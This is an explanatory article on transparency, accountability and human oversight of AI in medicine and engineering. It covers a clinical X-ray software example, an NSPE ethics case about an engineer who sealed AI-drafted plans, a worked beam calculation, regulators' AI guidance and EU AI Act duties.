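# Transparency, Accountability and Human Oversight of AI in Healthcare, Engineering and Other Regulated Professions

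## The three principles and the people they apply to

Laws, regulators and professional codes apply the principles of transparency, accountability and human oversight to artificial intelligence (AI) where its use can affect someone's health, safety or rights. In regulated professions such as medicine, engineering and aviation, the output of an AI system reaches the people it affects through a person or organization with legal duties. Transparency concerns what that person or organization can learn about the system, accountability concerns who has to answer for the result, and human oversight concerns whether anyone can overrule the system.

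For example, a hospital might buy software that searches chest X-rays for signs of disease. The software flags a shadow on one patient's lung. A physician looks at the image and the flag, decides what the shadow is, and signs a report on which the patient's treatment will depend. This software is *clinical decision support* because it gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The European Union's AI Act calls the company that developed the software and sells it under its own name the *provider*, and the hospital that uses it under its own authority the *deployer*. The Act places special requirements, including human oversight, on *high-risk* systems. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The *overseer* is the person the hospital assigns to oversee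 the software in use, who may or may not be the physician who signs the report.

### Transparency for different audiences

Transparency means giving a particular audience the information it needs to use, question or judge an AI system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts take this approach in their set of principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The audiences include the people who use a device, the patients who receive care with it, and the administrators, payers and governing bodies who make decisions about it. In the X-ray case, information has to travel along four routes.

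| From | To | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Hospital | The intended use, test results, patient groups that the training data covered poorly, and a way to test the software on the hospital's own images |
| Software | Physician | The flag, some indication of how certain it is, and a warning when an image falls outside the conditions of testing |
| Physician | Patient | The finding in plain language, and the part that the software played in it |
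| Hospital | Regulator | Records of performance, errors and later changes to the software |

Information can fail to reach the people who need it at any point. Suppose the company tells the hospital that its software performs worse on images from portable bedside machines, and the purchasing department files the document. The company has been transparent with its customer, but a physician who reads a bedside X-ray that night does not know about the weakness. The FDA principles therefore also cover timing. A buyer may need detailed information before the purchase, while a user may need a warning on the screen at a risky step and a notice when the software changes.

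Transparency covers more than explaining how a model works internally. The FDA principles treat "explainability", the degree to which a person can understand how a system reached its output, as one aspect of transparency, and recommend providing an explanation when it is available and easy to understand. A coloured overlay may show the physician which part of the image led to the flag, but not how often the software misses tumours in patients like this one. Test results for the software can show that without explaining the model. Neither kind of information guarantees good decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, cautions that explanations and transparency do not ensure that people understand a system or intervene reliably.

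### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A hospital can publish everything it knows about its software and still lack this kind of accountability if no one has to answer for a mistake.

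Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, possible consequences. Some consider reporting, justification and debate enough, but Bovens holds that without possible consequences an actor is only providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish, and because a forum may also reward good conduct. The consequences can range from a fine or disciplinary measure to a ruined reputation.

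Bovens developed the definition to study public bodies in the EU, but it also fits the X-ray case fairly well. The physician may have to explain her report to a medical board, the hospital may have to explain its purchase to a health regulator, and a court may question both. Each forum asks for different information and applies different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, so a physician can satisfy one forum but not another.

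Accountability is different from causing harm and from professional duty, though it is easily confused with both. If the physician signs the report without opening the image and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody has been harmed, but a medical board could still call on her to explain herself. A software fault can contribute to a missed tumour, but software cannot appear before a board. The physician's professional duty to read the image with care exists before anything goes wrong, whether or not anyone ever asks her about it.

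*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it is only one of the consequences an actor may face. An insurer can settle a patient's claim without the physician explaining anything. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes between legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight for clinical AI. It uses the term "accountability vacuum" for situations in which organizations have not clearly allocated these responsibilities or do not carry them out, though the law may still apply.

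### Three forms of human oversight

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can disregard, correct or stop it. Gaube and colleagues stress that it is a deliberate activity, for which an organization has to assign people, train them and give them a place in its structure. It is useful if a physician happens to notice that the software flags too many images, but the hospital cannot count on someone noticing by chance.

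Oversight can take place at different times. In the X-ray case, the physician approves each report before it takes effect. Under live monitoring, the system acts unless someone intervenes. For example, a hospital might let software send out reports on normal X-rays while a radiologist watches and can hold any of them back. An audit examines results that have already taken effect, as when a senior radiologist compares last month's reports with what the patients turned out to have. The audit comes too late to change most decisions about those patients, but it can lead the hospital to adjust or withdraw the software.

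*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares approval to a gate and live monitoring to a switch. Reports stay in the hospital until a physician approves them, but under live monitoring they all go out unless the radiologist intervenes. Baum and Laux class review as live monitoring even when a hospital holds back a week's reports until someone has reviewed them, because the reviewer can step in before any report takes effect. They also describe controlling a system in advance by setting limits on what it may do and revising them with experience, as a hospital does when it excludes children's X-rays from the software's use.

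The common labels for these arrangements are less dependable because their usage varies. Many authors call a person "in the loop" when the system needs their contribution and "on the loop" when they supervise from outside. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) adds a "human in command", who holds ultimate authority over the system. Its example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects a system's predictions about safety risks in a clinical trial. If the predictions have no effect without that approval, Baum and Laux would call the researcher a gate, and therefore "in the loop".

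Baum and Laux do not consider a mandatory signature to be oversight in itself. It makes the physician part of the process that produces the report, and someone who approves every output without judging it adds a step but no protection. They reserve "overseer" for a person whom the organization has prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene and substantially reduce the risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight somewhat more broadly. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A physician who examines each image before signing could meet that definition.

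An empty signature fails on either account. It is *nominal oversight*, which exists on paper but gives the overseer too little time, information or authority to change outcomes. European data protection guidelines do not count such involvement as human involvement. As the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) notes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a decision is still based solely on automated processing if someone routinely applies the machine's results without any actual influence on them.

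Another difficulty arises when one physician both uses and oversees the software. Daily use makes her familiar with it but may also make it harder for her to judge it impartially. Baum and Laux suggest adding overseers at other levels of the organization, and Gaube and colleagues describe how this could work for software that detects bleeding in head scans. The radiologist corrects errors in individual reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for gradual declines in the software's performance.

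### When oversight is effective

None of the three forms guarantees that the overseer can do any good. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it (causal power), the person knows about both the risk and the action (epistemic access), is able to carry the action out (self-control), and wants to (fitting intentions).

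The physician in the X-ray case has causal power over her own report, since she can reject the flag and write what she thinks. But if only the company can change the threshold at which the software flags a shadow, she has no causal power over that threshold. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but make no difference, such as a broken stop button or an objection that nobody considers. The EDPS describes a real case from 2020, when the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

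Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to make a decision. The physician needs to see the image and know something about the patient's history and the software's weaknesses. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary, but the forgotten document about bedside machines would matter here, so a failure of transparency can become a failure of oversight.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. A physician at the end of a long night shift may lack it, and so may anyone whose monitoring task is so dull that their attention wanders. The way an organization designs the job can undermine fitting intentions. A hospital that rewards the physician for the number of reports she signs gives her a reason to accept flags quickly. Accountability can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues point out that a duty to explain themselves may make overseers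 more careful, but that they may stop overriding the system if they must file a report each time.

Sterz and colleagues also connect effectiveness to moral responsibility. In their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it, and effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the hospital leaves the physician a few seconds per image, it reduces both her effectiveness and her moral responsibility. Her signature is still on the report, though, and a medical board may still ask her about it. Gaube and colleagues speak of an illusion of control when people carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm. People in this position seem to notice it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and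 saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one.

The four conditions are a way of examining a case. How much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold open. They also caution against reading their account of moral responsibility as a legal one.

Even an overseer with enough time and authority is prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The physician might accept a mistaken flag, or overlook a tumour because the software flagged nothing. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about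 training, and cite evidence that people who have practised on a system's errors become better at spotting them. Both views can be right if training reduces the bias without removing it. Reliable software makes the bias more likely, because people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right.

### What is different about licensed professions

Many people supervise machines at work, but physicians and licensed engineers do so under additional obligations. The law restricts entry to their professions, usually to people who have completed recognized training and passed examinations, and reserves certain acts, such as sealing engineering drawings, for licence holders. Physicians also owe their patients a duty of care, a legal obligation to work with the skill expected of a competent member of the profession. Using software does not by itself release them from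 this duty.

Sanctions can also fall on individuals. Bovens describes how professional bodies issue codes that bind their members and enforce them through review by peers. After a medical error, a disciplinary tribunal assesses how far the individual physician's performance met professional standards. In serious cases, the physician may lose the right to practise.

Bovens considers this individual approach fairer than blaming whoever is at the top, or every member of an organization equally, because it judges each person by what they contributed. But contributions can be hard to trace when many people had a part in a result, which he calls the problem of many hands. In the X-ray case, engineers at the company chose the training data, a hospital committee bought the software, and a manager decided how many images a physician should read in an hour. A medical tribunal may have no authority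 over any of them. A court or regulator can avoid part of the difficulty by holding the hospital accountable as an organization, but that does not settle who inside it should have acted differently.

*Role clarity* means that an organization has decided and recorded who selects, checks, oversees, stops and answers for an AI system. It is easier to identify these people if the hospital settled their roles beforehand. In a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the EDPS (2026) asks organizations to define and document oversight clearly and support it with training. Naming people is not always enough. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse.

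An inquiry into any case of this kind must therefore establish what the responsible person knew about the system and the output in front of them, what they could have changed with the time and authority they had, who answered for the outcome and to whom, and who had assigned the roles.

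## An engineer who seals work drafted by AI

In the United States and Canada, licensed engineers put a seal, a stamp or electronic mark that identifies them, on the drawings, specifications and reports they issue. By applying the seal, an engineer takes professional responsibility for the document. Engineers may seal only work done under their own direction and control, a requirement called *responsible charge*. The profession has argued since at least the 1980s about how much direction and control this takes, and AI tools that can draft a whole set of plans have reopened the argument.

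### Engineer A's report and plans

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a US membership body whose Board of Ethical Review applies the society's code of ethics to cases with unnamed engineers. The board gives opinions, but the states decide on licences. The board's Case 24-02, published as NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer with several years of experience who has strong technical skills but is less confident in writing.

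A client hires this Engineer A for two jobs. The first is a report on an organic compound that has become a contaminant of concern, with an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A has observed for over a year. The second is a set of plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer B, a supervisor who used to review Engineer A's drafts, has retired, and no replacement is mentioned in the facts.

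Engineer A uses AI for both jobs. For the report, the engineer enters the client's information into open-source AI software and gets a first draft after a few refining prompts. Engineer A then reviews the draft thoroughly, checking key facts against journal articles, using a search engine to make sure the phrasing does not match existing text, and rewording some passages. Engineer A seals the report and sends it to the client marked as a draft, without mentioning AI.

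Engineer A gives the plans much less attention. The engineer enters the client's information into an AI drafting tool that is new to the market and that the engineer has never used. The tool produces basic layouts and technical specifications. Engineer A looks them over quickly, adjusts a few elements to fit the site and sends them off, again without mentioning AI.

The client finds the report satisfactory but remarks that it reads as if two people had written it, because the introduction is much more polished than the analysis of the groundwater data. The plans, however, have some dimensions that do not line up and lack key safety features that local regulations require. The client tells Engineer A to revise the plans.

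The board judged the two jobs separately and found the use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text much like an intern's draft, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But Engineer A had no permission to share the client's private information, and the report lacked the technical citations it needed.

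On the first of these faults, the board considered uploading the information to an "open-source interface" equivalent to placing it in the public domain. That is too broad, because an engineer can run open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, on an office computer without sending data anywhere. The client's privacy depends on where the information goes and who may keep it, and the facts of the case do not establish either. The finding is sound if the software ran on an outside company's servers.

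The board took the plans more seriously. It found that Engineer A could ethically use an AI drafting tool, but acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans. (The facts mention a seal only on the report, but the board assumed in its conclusion that the plans were sealed too.) In the board's view, Engineer A had the expertise to find the errors but did not look closely enough. It contrasted this with its Case 98-3, in which an engineer with no experience of designing facilities began to offer such services after buying a CD-ROM that promised to make designing any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse.

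Engineer A was in a stronger position than the physician in the X-ray example. The engineer could change every line of the plans and, as far as the facts show, was under no pressure to hurry. But the engineer knew too little about the tool and had lost a second reader. The client caught the errors, but many clients would not know enough to do so.

### Responsible charge before AI

The board based part of its reasoning on NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* (2017, revised 2019). The statement starts from the model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of US licensing boards, which defines responsible charge as the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. NSPE adds that engineers must be actively engaged "from conception to completion" and must make the engineering decisions personally or through others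 under their supervisory authority. Reviewing drawings after they are prepared, without involvement in their design and development, does not count as responsible charge. Read literally, the statement means that an engineer who asks an AI tool for a finished design cannot seal it, however carefully they review it.

NSPE's board has gone back and forth on this question. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans that his staff had prepared. He helped set the concept and design requirements and answered technical questions, but the firm had too many projects for him to check each design in detail, and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found this unethical. It read "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to perform every task in preparing the drawings. Many engineers objected that few firms worked that way.

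Four years later, the board relaxed its position in Case 90-6, published as NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, its first case on computerized design. One engineer had sealed documents he prepared with a computer-aided drafting and design (CADD) system, and another had sealed documents that people under his direction and control prepared with one. The board approved of both. It also revised its view of the chief engineer, who could ethically have sealed his staff's plans if he had "checked and reviewed" them "in some detail". The board explained that an ethical code should not impose an impossible standard on the profession.

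The 1990 opinion named AI as the next step after CADD. It warned that engineers might come to use such systems as a crutch or a substitute for judgement, and that past success with a system might lead them to adopt a solution they had neither prepared nor fully understood, a tendency researchers would now call automation bias.

NSPE's later opinion *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (Case 20-2) retraces this history and acknowledges that the position statement "goes further" than the earlier cases. In this case, a public agency's staff chose a repair method for each segment of its underground utility lines and hired a firm to draw the plans. The agency then asked the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer was qualified to do the design and had reviewed the drawings, but had made none of the engineering decisions. The board decided that sealing the drawings would be unethical, and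 called sealing other people's designs in this way "plan-stamping".

Case 20-2 supports the strict position less strongly than it appears to. The agency had not given the firm the data on the condition of the lines, so the engineer could not have verified the repair methods, and sealing the work would also have failed the more lenient test of Case 90-6. The board did not say how it would judge an engineer who took no part in a design but had all the data and checked everything.

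### Whether a careful check is enough

The case for accepting such an independent check is that it tests the design itself, and whether a building stands depends on its design, no matter who drafted it. An engineer who attends every meeting from the first sketch onwards can still overlook a mistake.

Some regulators come close to this view. APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) tells engineers in Alberta to treat AI results like those of software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. North Carolina can draw on a long-standing practice from outside AI. According to a summary of the state's guidance by the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), an engineer may adapt someone else's standard design to a particular site. That engineer reviews the plans for adequacy, building code compliance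 and suitability for the site, and takes responsibility for the adaptation.

Ontario's regulator, PEO (2019), describes a case in which an outside check caught a weak design. An engineer's calculations wrongly showed that a beam had a safety factor of more than 2.2, meaning that it could carry over twice the specified load. Engineers at another firm, Stantec, did their own calculations while reviewing the project. They concluded that the splice connections already in place were too weak, and they required temporary supports under the floor. When the first engineer recalculated, he agreed that the original design was not strong enough.

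However, it is harder to notice what a finished drawing lacks than to find fault with what it contains. The safety features in Case 24-02 were missing, and only someone who already knew that the regulations required them would have noticed. A drawing also leaves out many of the designer's choices, such as assumptions about the ground or the use of a room. An engineer who took part in those choices knows about them, but a later reviewer has to reconstruct them and may be inclined to trust a tidy set of plans.

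The board's treatment of Engineer A falls between the two views. It quoted the strict position statement when it condemned the handling of the plans, but it accepted that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control. Engineer A's part in the two jobs was much the same until the drafts appeared, apart from the refining prompts for the report. The main difference was the quality of the review that followed, so the board evidently gave considerable weight to a thorough check.

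It was not the only thing that mattered, because the board also described what an engineer should do beforehand. As with an intern, the engineer should outline guidelines and constraints for the solution, then consider and challenge the result, and accept it only after understanding it. The board did not decide how detailed the constraints must be or whether a well-written prompt could contain them.

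### Checking a beam by hand

A small calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose an AI tool designs a simply supported floor beam, which rests on a support at each end and is free to rotate there. The beam has a span, L, of 6 m and carries a load, w, of 10 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), about the weight of one tonne on every metre. The engineer wants to check the maximum bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends the beam, because the beam must be able to resist it.

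The total load is 10 × 6 = 60 kN, and each support carries half of it, 30 kN. The moment is greatest in the middle of the span. There it equals the force at one support times its distance of 3 m, minus the 30 kN of load on that half of the beam times the 1.5 m to the centre of that load:

30 × 3 − 30 × 1.5 = 45 kNm

The general formula gives the same result:

wL²/8 = 10 × 6²/8 = 45 kNm

This takes a minute and needs no software. If the AI draft gives a moment of 30 kNm, the engineer knows something is wrong and can guess the cause, since wL²/12 is the formula for a beam with rigidly fixed ends. But the engineer has taken the load, the span and the supports from the same draft. The table compares errors in the calculation with errors in those inputs.

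| Error in the AI draft | Moment in the draft | Engineer's check | True moment | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for a beam with fixed ends | 30 kNm | 45 kNm | 45 kNm | Yes |
| Misplaced decimal point | 4.5 kNm | 45 kNm | 45 kNm | Yes |
| Load of 10 kN/m, but the room will hold heavy shelving that brings it to 15 kN/m | 45 kNm | 45 kNm | 67.5 kNm | No |
| Span of 6 m, but the supports on site are 7 m apart | 45 kNm | 45 kNm | 61.25 kNm | No |
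| Support at both ends, but the real beam is fixed at one end and free at the other | 45 kNm | 45 kNm | 180 kNm | No |

A wrong load can make a dangerous design look safe. Suppose the tool has picked a beam that can resist a moment of 60 kNm. The beam has a third more strength than it needs for the calculated moment of 45 kNm (60/45 ≈ 1.33), but it is too weak for the true moment of 67.5 kNm (60/67.5 ≈ 0.89). Repeating the calculation with the same load will give 45 kNm each time. To find the error, the engineer has to work out the load again from the purpose of the room, the weight of the floor and the building code.

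Even if the bending moment is correct, the beam might still sag too much, buckle sideways or have weak connections, as in the Ontario case. Checking the bending calculations also would not reveal that a set of plans lacks a safety feature.

A second AI tool given the same inputs will also return 45 kNm, so it does not solve the problem. AI review has already failed in patent law. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, describes a patent attorney who used one generative AI tool to draft proposed interpretations of a patent's terms and another to review them, but erroneous citations still reached the court.

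What a check can catch therefore depends on where it begins. An engineer who starts from the AI's drawings can confirm that the calculations follow from the assumptions. Starting from the site, the client's needs and the code lets the engineer test the assumptions too, but it means remaking most of the important design decisions, which is close to the involvement that NSPE demands. (For clinical software, US law raises the related question of whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.) A check this thorough should be enough to protect the public, but it uses up some of the time that the AI saved, which gives a busy engineer a reason to settle for the quick look that Engineer A gave the plans.

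NSPE's stricter wording may be easier for regulators to enforce. Sketches, site notes and messages to colleagues can show whether an engineer took part in the design, but how attentively someone read a drawing is difficult to prove afterwards.

### Telling the client about AI

In its third finding in Case 24-02, the board compared AI with other design software and concluded that Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about using it, unless their contract required this. The board added that ethical principles favour transparency when AI plays a substantial role, and that engineers should consider disclosing its use when its role in the final product is significant.

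In the reasoning before this conclusion, however, the board wrote that AI had fundamentally shaped both the report and the plans, "warranting disclosure" under the section of the code that requires engineers to give credit for engineering work. Because the conclusion is the board's formal answer, the opinion is best read as finding no general duty to disclose, but an engineer could quote either passage.

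In practice, the duty of confidentiality sometimes leads engineers to disclose their use of AI. Engineer A needed the client's permission before putting private information into an outside tool, and could hardly have asked for it without mentioning the tool. The board thought disclosure could have prevented misunderstandings and strengthened trust, but a note that the engineer had used AI would not have restored the missing safety features. A client learns more from hearing which parts the AI drafted and how the engineer checked them.

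PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, has since gone further than NSPE. *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires engineers and geoscientists to tell clients, regulators or other stakeholders when AI materially influences what they deliver. They must also tell clients when AI influences a project's outcomes, timelines or costs, so that the client's consent is informed. Under this guideline, Engineer A would have had to tell the client about the drafting tool.

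### Newer guidance for engineers

There is little dispute that engineers can use AI as a tool but not as a substitute for their professional judgement. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors regards AI software as a tool that the state's engineering law does not directly ban, and the American Society of Civil Engineers says in a policy statement that AI cannot replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer (ASCE, 2024). The bodies that have written more detailed guidance differ over what engineers must do to show that they used their judgement.

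NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to engineers and surveyors in January 2026. In the accompanying letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the board mentions a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to produce plans and technical analyses. NCEES wants engineers to perform independent checks before anyone acts on AI output, and to document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind it. For the beam, this would put the load of 10 kN/m on record, where a colleague could question it. The statement was not part of Idaho's law or rules when the board circulated it for "awareness and consideration". NCEES leaves the specific rules to its member boards.

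The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) in July 2025. The guidelines build on the state's rule on responsible charge, which requires an engineer to have authority to change, reject or approve work while it is in progress as well as at the end. The state loosened another part of that rule in May 2024. Before then, engineers could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees, as Tripp explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (2024). The board has relaxed the limits on whom an engineer may direct more than the requirement to direct the work.

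The guidelines require engineers who use AI to be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. This is sensible for a bending moment but harder to apply to a generated report or a layout the software chose from thousands of possibilities, because a competent engineer working alone would probably produce something different and equally good. Reproducing a result also would not catch an incorrect load, but the board covers this separately by telling engineers to use only data they have verified as accurate and complete.

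North Carolina's guidelines also emphasize record-keeping. Engineers should keep their calculations, drawings, data inputs and outputs, assessments of the AI tools, and the procedures they used to validate the results, in a form that supports their claim of responsible charge. Such records could have shown that Engineer A reviewed the report thoroughly, while the thin file on the plans would have suggested a weaker review. The guidelines do not require engineers to tell clients that they used AI.

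PEGNL's guideline, which its board approved in May 2026, is the most detailed of the group. The evidence it requires depends on the tool. For a model built in-house, engineers must be able to show where the data came from, how they verified the results and how a qualified professional reviewed them. For a tool based on a large language model, such as a commercial AI assistant, PEGNL accepts that the developer may not disclose the training data and that users cannot inspect the internal logic. It asks instead for research into the vendor, evidence that the tool suits the task, and more human review to make up for the lack of transparency. Engineers must verify AI output independently, using "traditional methods or professional judgment". The word "or" weakens this requirement, because an engineer could claim to have exercised judgement after a cursory look.

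PEGNL also places duties on engineering firms, whereas the story of Engineer A gives no role to an employer, if there was one. Firms in the province must have internal policies that name the approved tools and workflows, set up quality assurance for AI output and provide for regular audits. They must also train their staff and deal with anyone who does not comply. Under such a policy, someone would have had to decide whether a drafting tool new to the market was fit for use, and who would review the drafts after Engineer B retired. HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026) reports that an ACEC study of engineering firms similarly treats AI as a matter for a firm's leadership and several of its departments.

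In 2026 Engineers Europe, which brings together national engineering bodies, published a working group's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*. In it, Cortis, Edman and colleagues describe the authority to sign off work as personal, so an engineer cannot delegate it to a tool. They match the amount of review to three levels of risk. Improving the clarity of a text needs only a basic review. A technical summary needs a competent engineer to compare it with known data, calculations or standards. Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical elements or formal sign-off needs formal verification and validation, a clear trail back to the source data and assumptions, and an independent review.

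Under this scheme, Engineer A reversed the levels of review by checking the text thoroughly and the plans only cursorily. The note's distinction between verification and validation also applies to the beam. Verification means confirming that a moment of 45 kNm follows from a load of 10 kN/m, and validation means checking whether 10 kN/m is the right load for the room.

Britain's Engineering Council issued its *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* with the Royal Academy of Engineering in February 2026. The statement asks engineers to consider the risks and ethical implications of technologies such as AI as fully as is reasonably practicable. It expects them to work with care and diligence, stay within their competence and be open about uncertainty. Engineer A's quick look at the plans would fall short of that. But the two bodies describe these as principles and "not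 rules", and the statement requires no specific checks, records or disclosures for AI.

Nearly all of this guidance places the burden on the engineer who uses the tool. PEGNL does not accept built-in engineering software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. The company that made Engineer A's drafting tool would not answer to any professional body unless it employed licensed engineers. APEGA does require licensed professionals who create AI products in their practice to authenticate and validate them. NSPE goes further and argues that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of professional licensure.

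### Discipline so far

As of early December 2026, no engineering regulator appears to have published a disciplinary decision in English about AI-assisted work. Readers can therefore only infer how a tribunal would apply the guidance. NSPE is still working on the subject, and its AI Workgroup was consulting universities, engineering firms, insurers and lawyers in the autumn, according to NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026).

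Patent practice has moved faster. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the US Patent and Trademark Office published its first disciplinary order based on the use of AI in August 2026. The office publicly reprimanded the attorney in Kline's account, whose court filing cited AI-invented passages as if they came from the record of the patent in dispute. One reason for the difference may be that an opponent can look up a false citation within minutes, while a wrong load on a beam can go unnoticed for years. Even if someone finds the error, the drawing may not show that the number came from AI.

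Engineering tribunals have dealt with the same failings in cases without AI. The closest parallel is from British Columbia. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Discipline Notice* (2026) describes an engineer who authenticated a structural drawing for a 580-square-metre prefabricated steel building. Someone without a licence had prepared the drawing without his involvement or direct supervision. It did not comply with the building code and wrongly showed the arch trusses as continuous members, an error that any calculation based on the drawing would have repeated. The engineer had also failed to obtain a documented independent review. He admitted professional misconduct and may not apply for reinstatement for two years. Almost the same charges would have applied if an AI tool had produced the drawing.

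The regulator treated his lack of involvement and the lack of an independent review as separate failings, so in British Columbia neither the engineer's own involvement nor an independent review can replace the other. Reviewers can face discipline as well. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Discipline Notice* (2025) describes an engineer who independently reviewed another engineer's structural drawings and missed numerous deficiencies, including inadequate details of how the walls connected to the roof. The regulator suspended him for a month and ordered further training and a later review of his practice.

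Engineers have not been excused for relying on ordinary software either. In a case about inadequate structural design, an Ontario discipline panel reminded an engineer that software is an important tool but does not replace analytical skills (PEO, 2023). APEGA intends to review complaints about AI as it would any others. PEGNL has said its complaints committee will look for evidence of where the data came from or of research into the vendor, for the steps the engineer took to verify the output, for professional oversight, and for openness about AI in the report. Engineer A could have produced some of this for the report but very little for the plans.

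## A European hospital under the AI Act

Unlike most guidance for engineers, the EU's AI Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. Suppose the hospital with the chest X-ray software is in the EU and has not yet signed the contract. The Act gives duties to the company as provider and the hospital as deployer, but hardly any to the physician the hospital employs, who still owes her patients a duty of care under other law. Most of the Act's duties for the company and the hospital do not apply yet, and EU lawmakers are working on a reform that could remove many of them for medical devices.

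### Why the software is high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use. Evaluating job applicants is one listed use. Many AI systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices, are also high-risk.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, includes the test for regulated products in Article 6(1). The AI system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. Annex I includes the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), and software that searches X-rays for disease is a medical device in its own right. The MDR generally puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher. A company cannot sell devices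 in these classes without an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has approved for this work.

The company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that a physician makes the final decision. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but the exemption covers only the uses in Annex III. The July 2026 amendments clarified that AI functions that serve only convenience or efficiency are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. This could help the maker of an X-ray machine with a power-saving feature, but not the company, whose software is itself the regulated product.

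### When a hospital becomes the provider

The hospital is normally the deployer because it uses the software under its own authority. A radiologist who bought the same software for her own practice would be the deployer herself.

Under Article 25, however, a deployer such as the hospital takes on the much heavier duties of a provider if it puts its own name on the software or makes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the company did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the model on the hospital's own images could qualify, but moving the threshold for flags within a range the company has already assessed should not.

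A hospital could also become a provider by letting its staff use a general-purpose AI assistant to read X-rays. If the assistant's developer did not intend it for diagnosis, the hospital has changed its purpose and turned it into a high-risk system. The hospital would then be responsible for the conformity assessment, the technical documentation and a provider's other duties under the Act. The developer normally has to help the hospital with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

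### What the company must tell the hospital

Article 13 requires the company to supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. These must cover the software's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, how that accuracy was measured, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, such as the use of images from portable bedside machines. The company must also describe foreseeable health risks, the maintenance and updates the software needs, changes it has already planned, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how the hospital can collect and interpret the software's logs.

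Article 13 requires some items only "when appropriate" or "where applicable", including results for particular groups of patients, specifications for the input images and information that helps to explain an output. A company might use this wording to leave out results by age or sex, so the hospital should ask for them before it buys. The hospital also has to negotiate any trial of the software on its own images, because Article 13 does not oblige the company to allow one.

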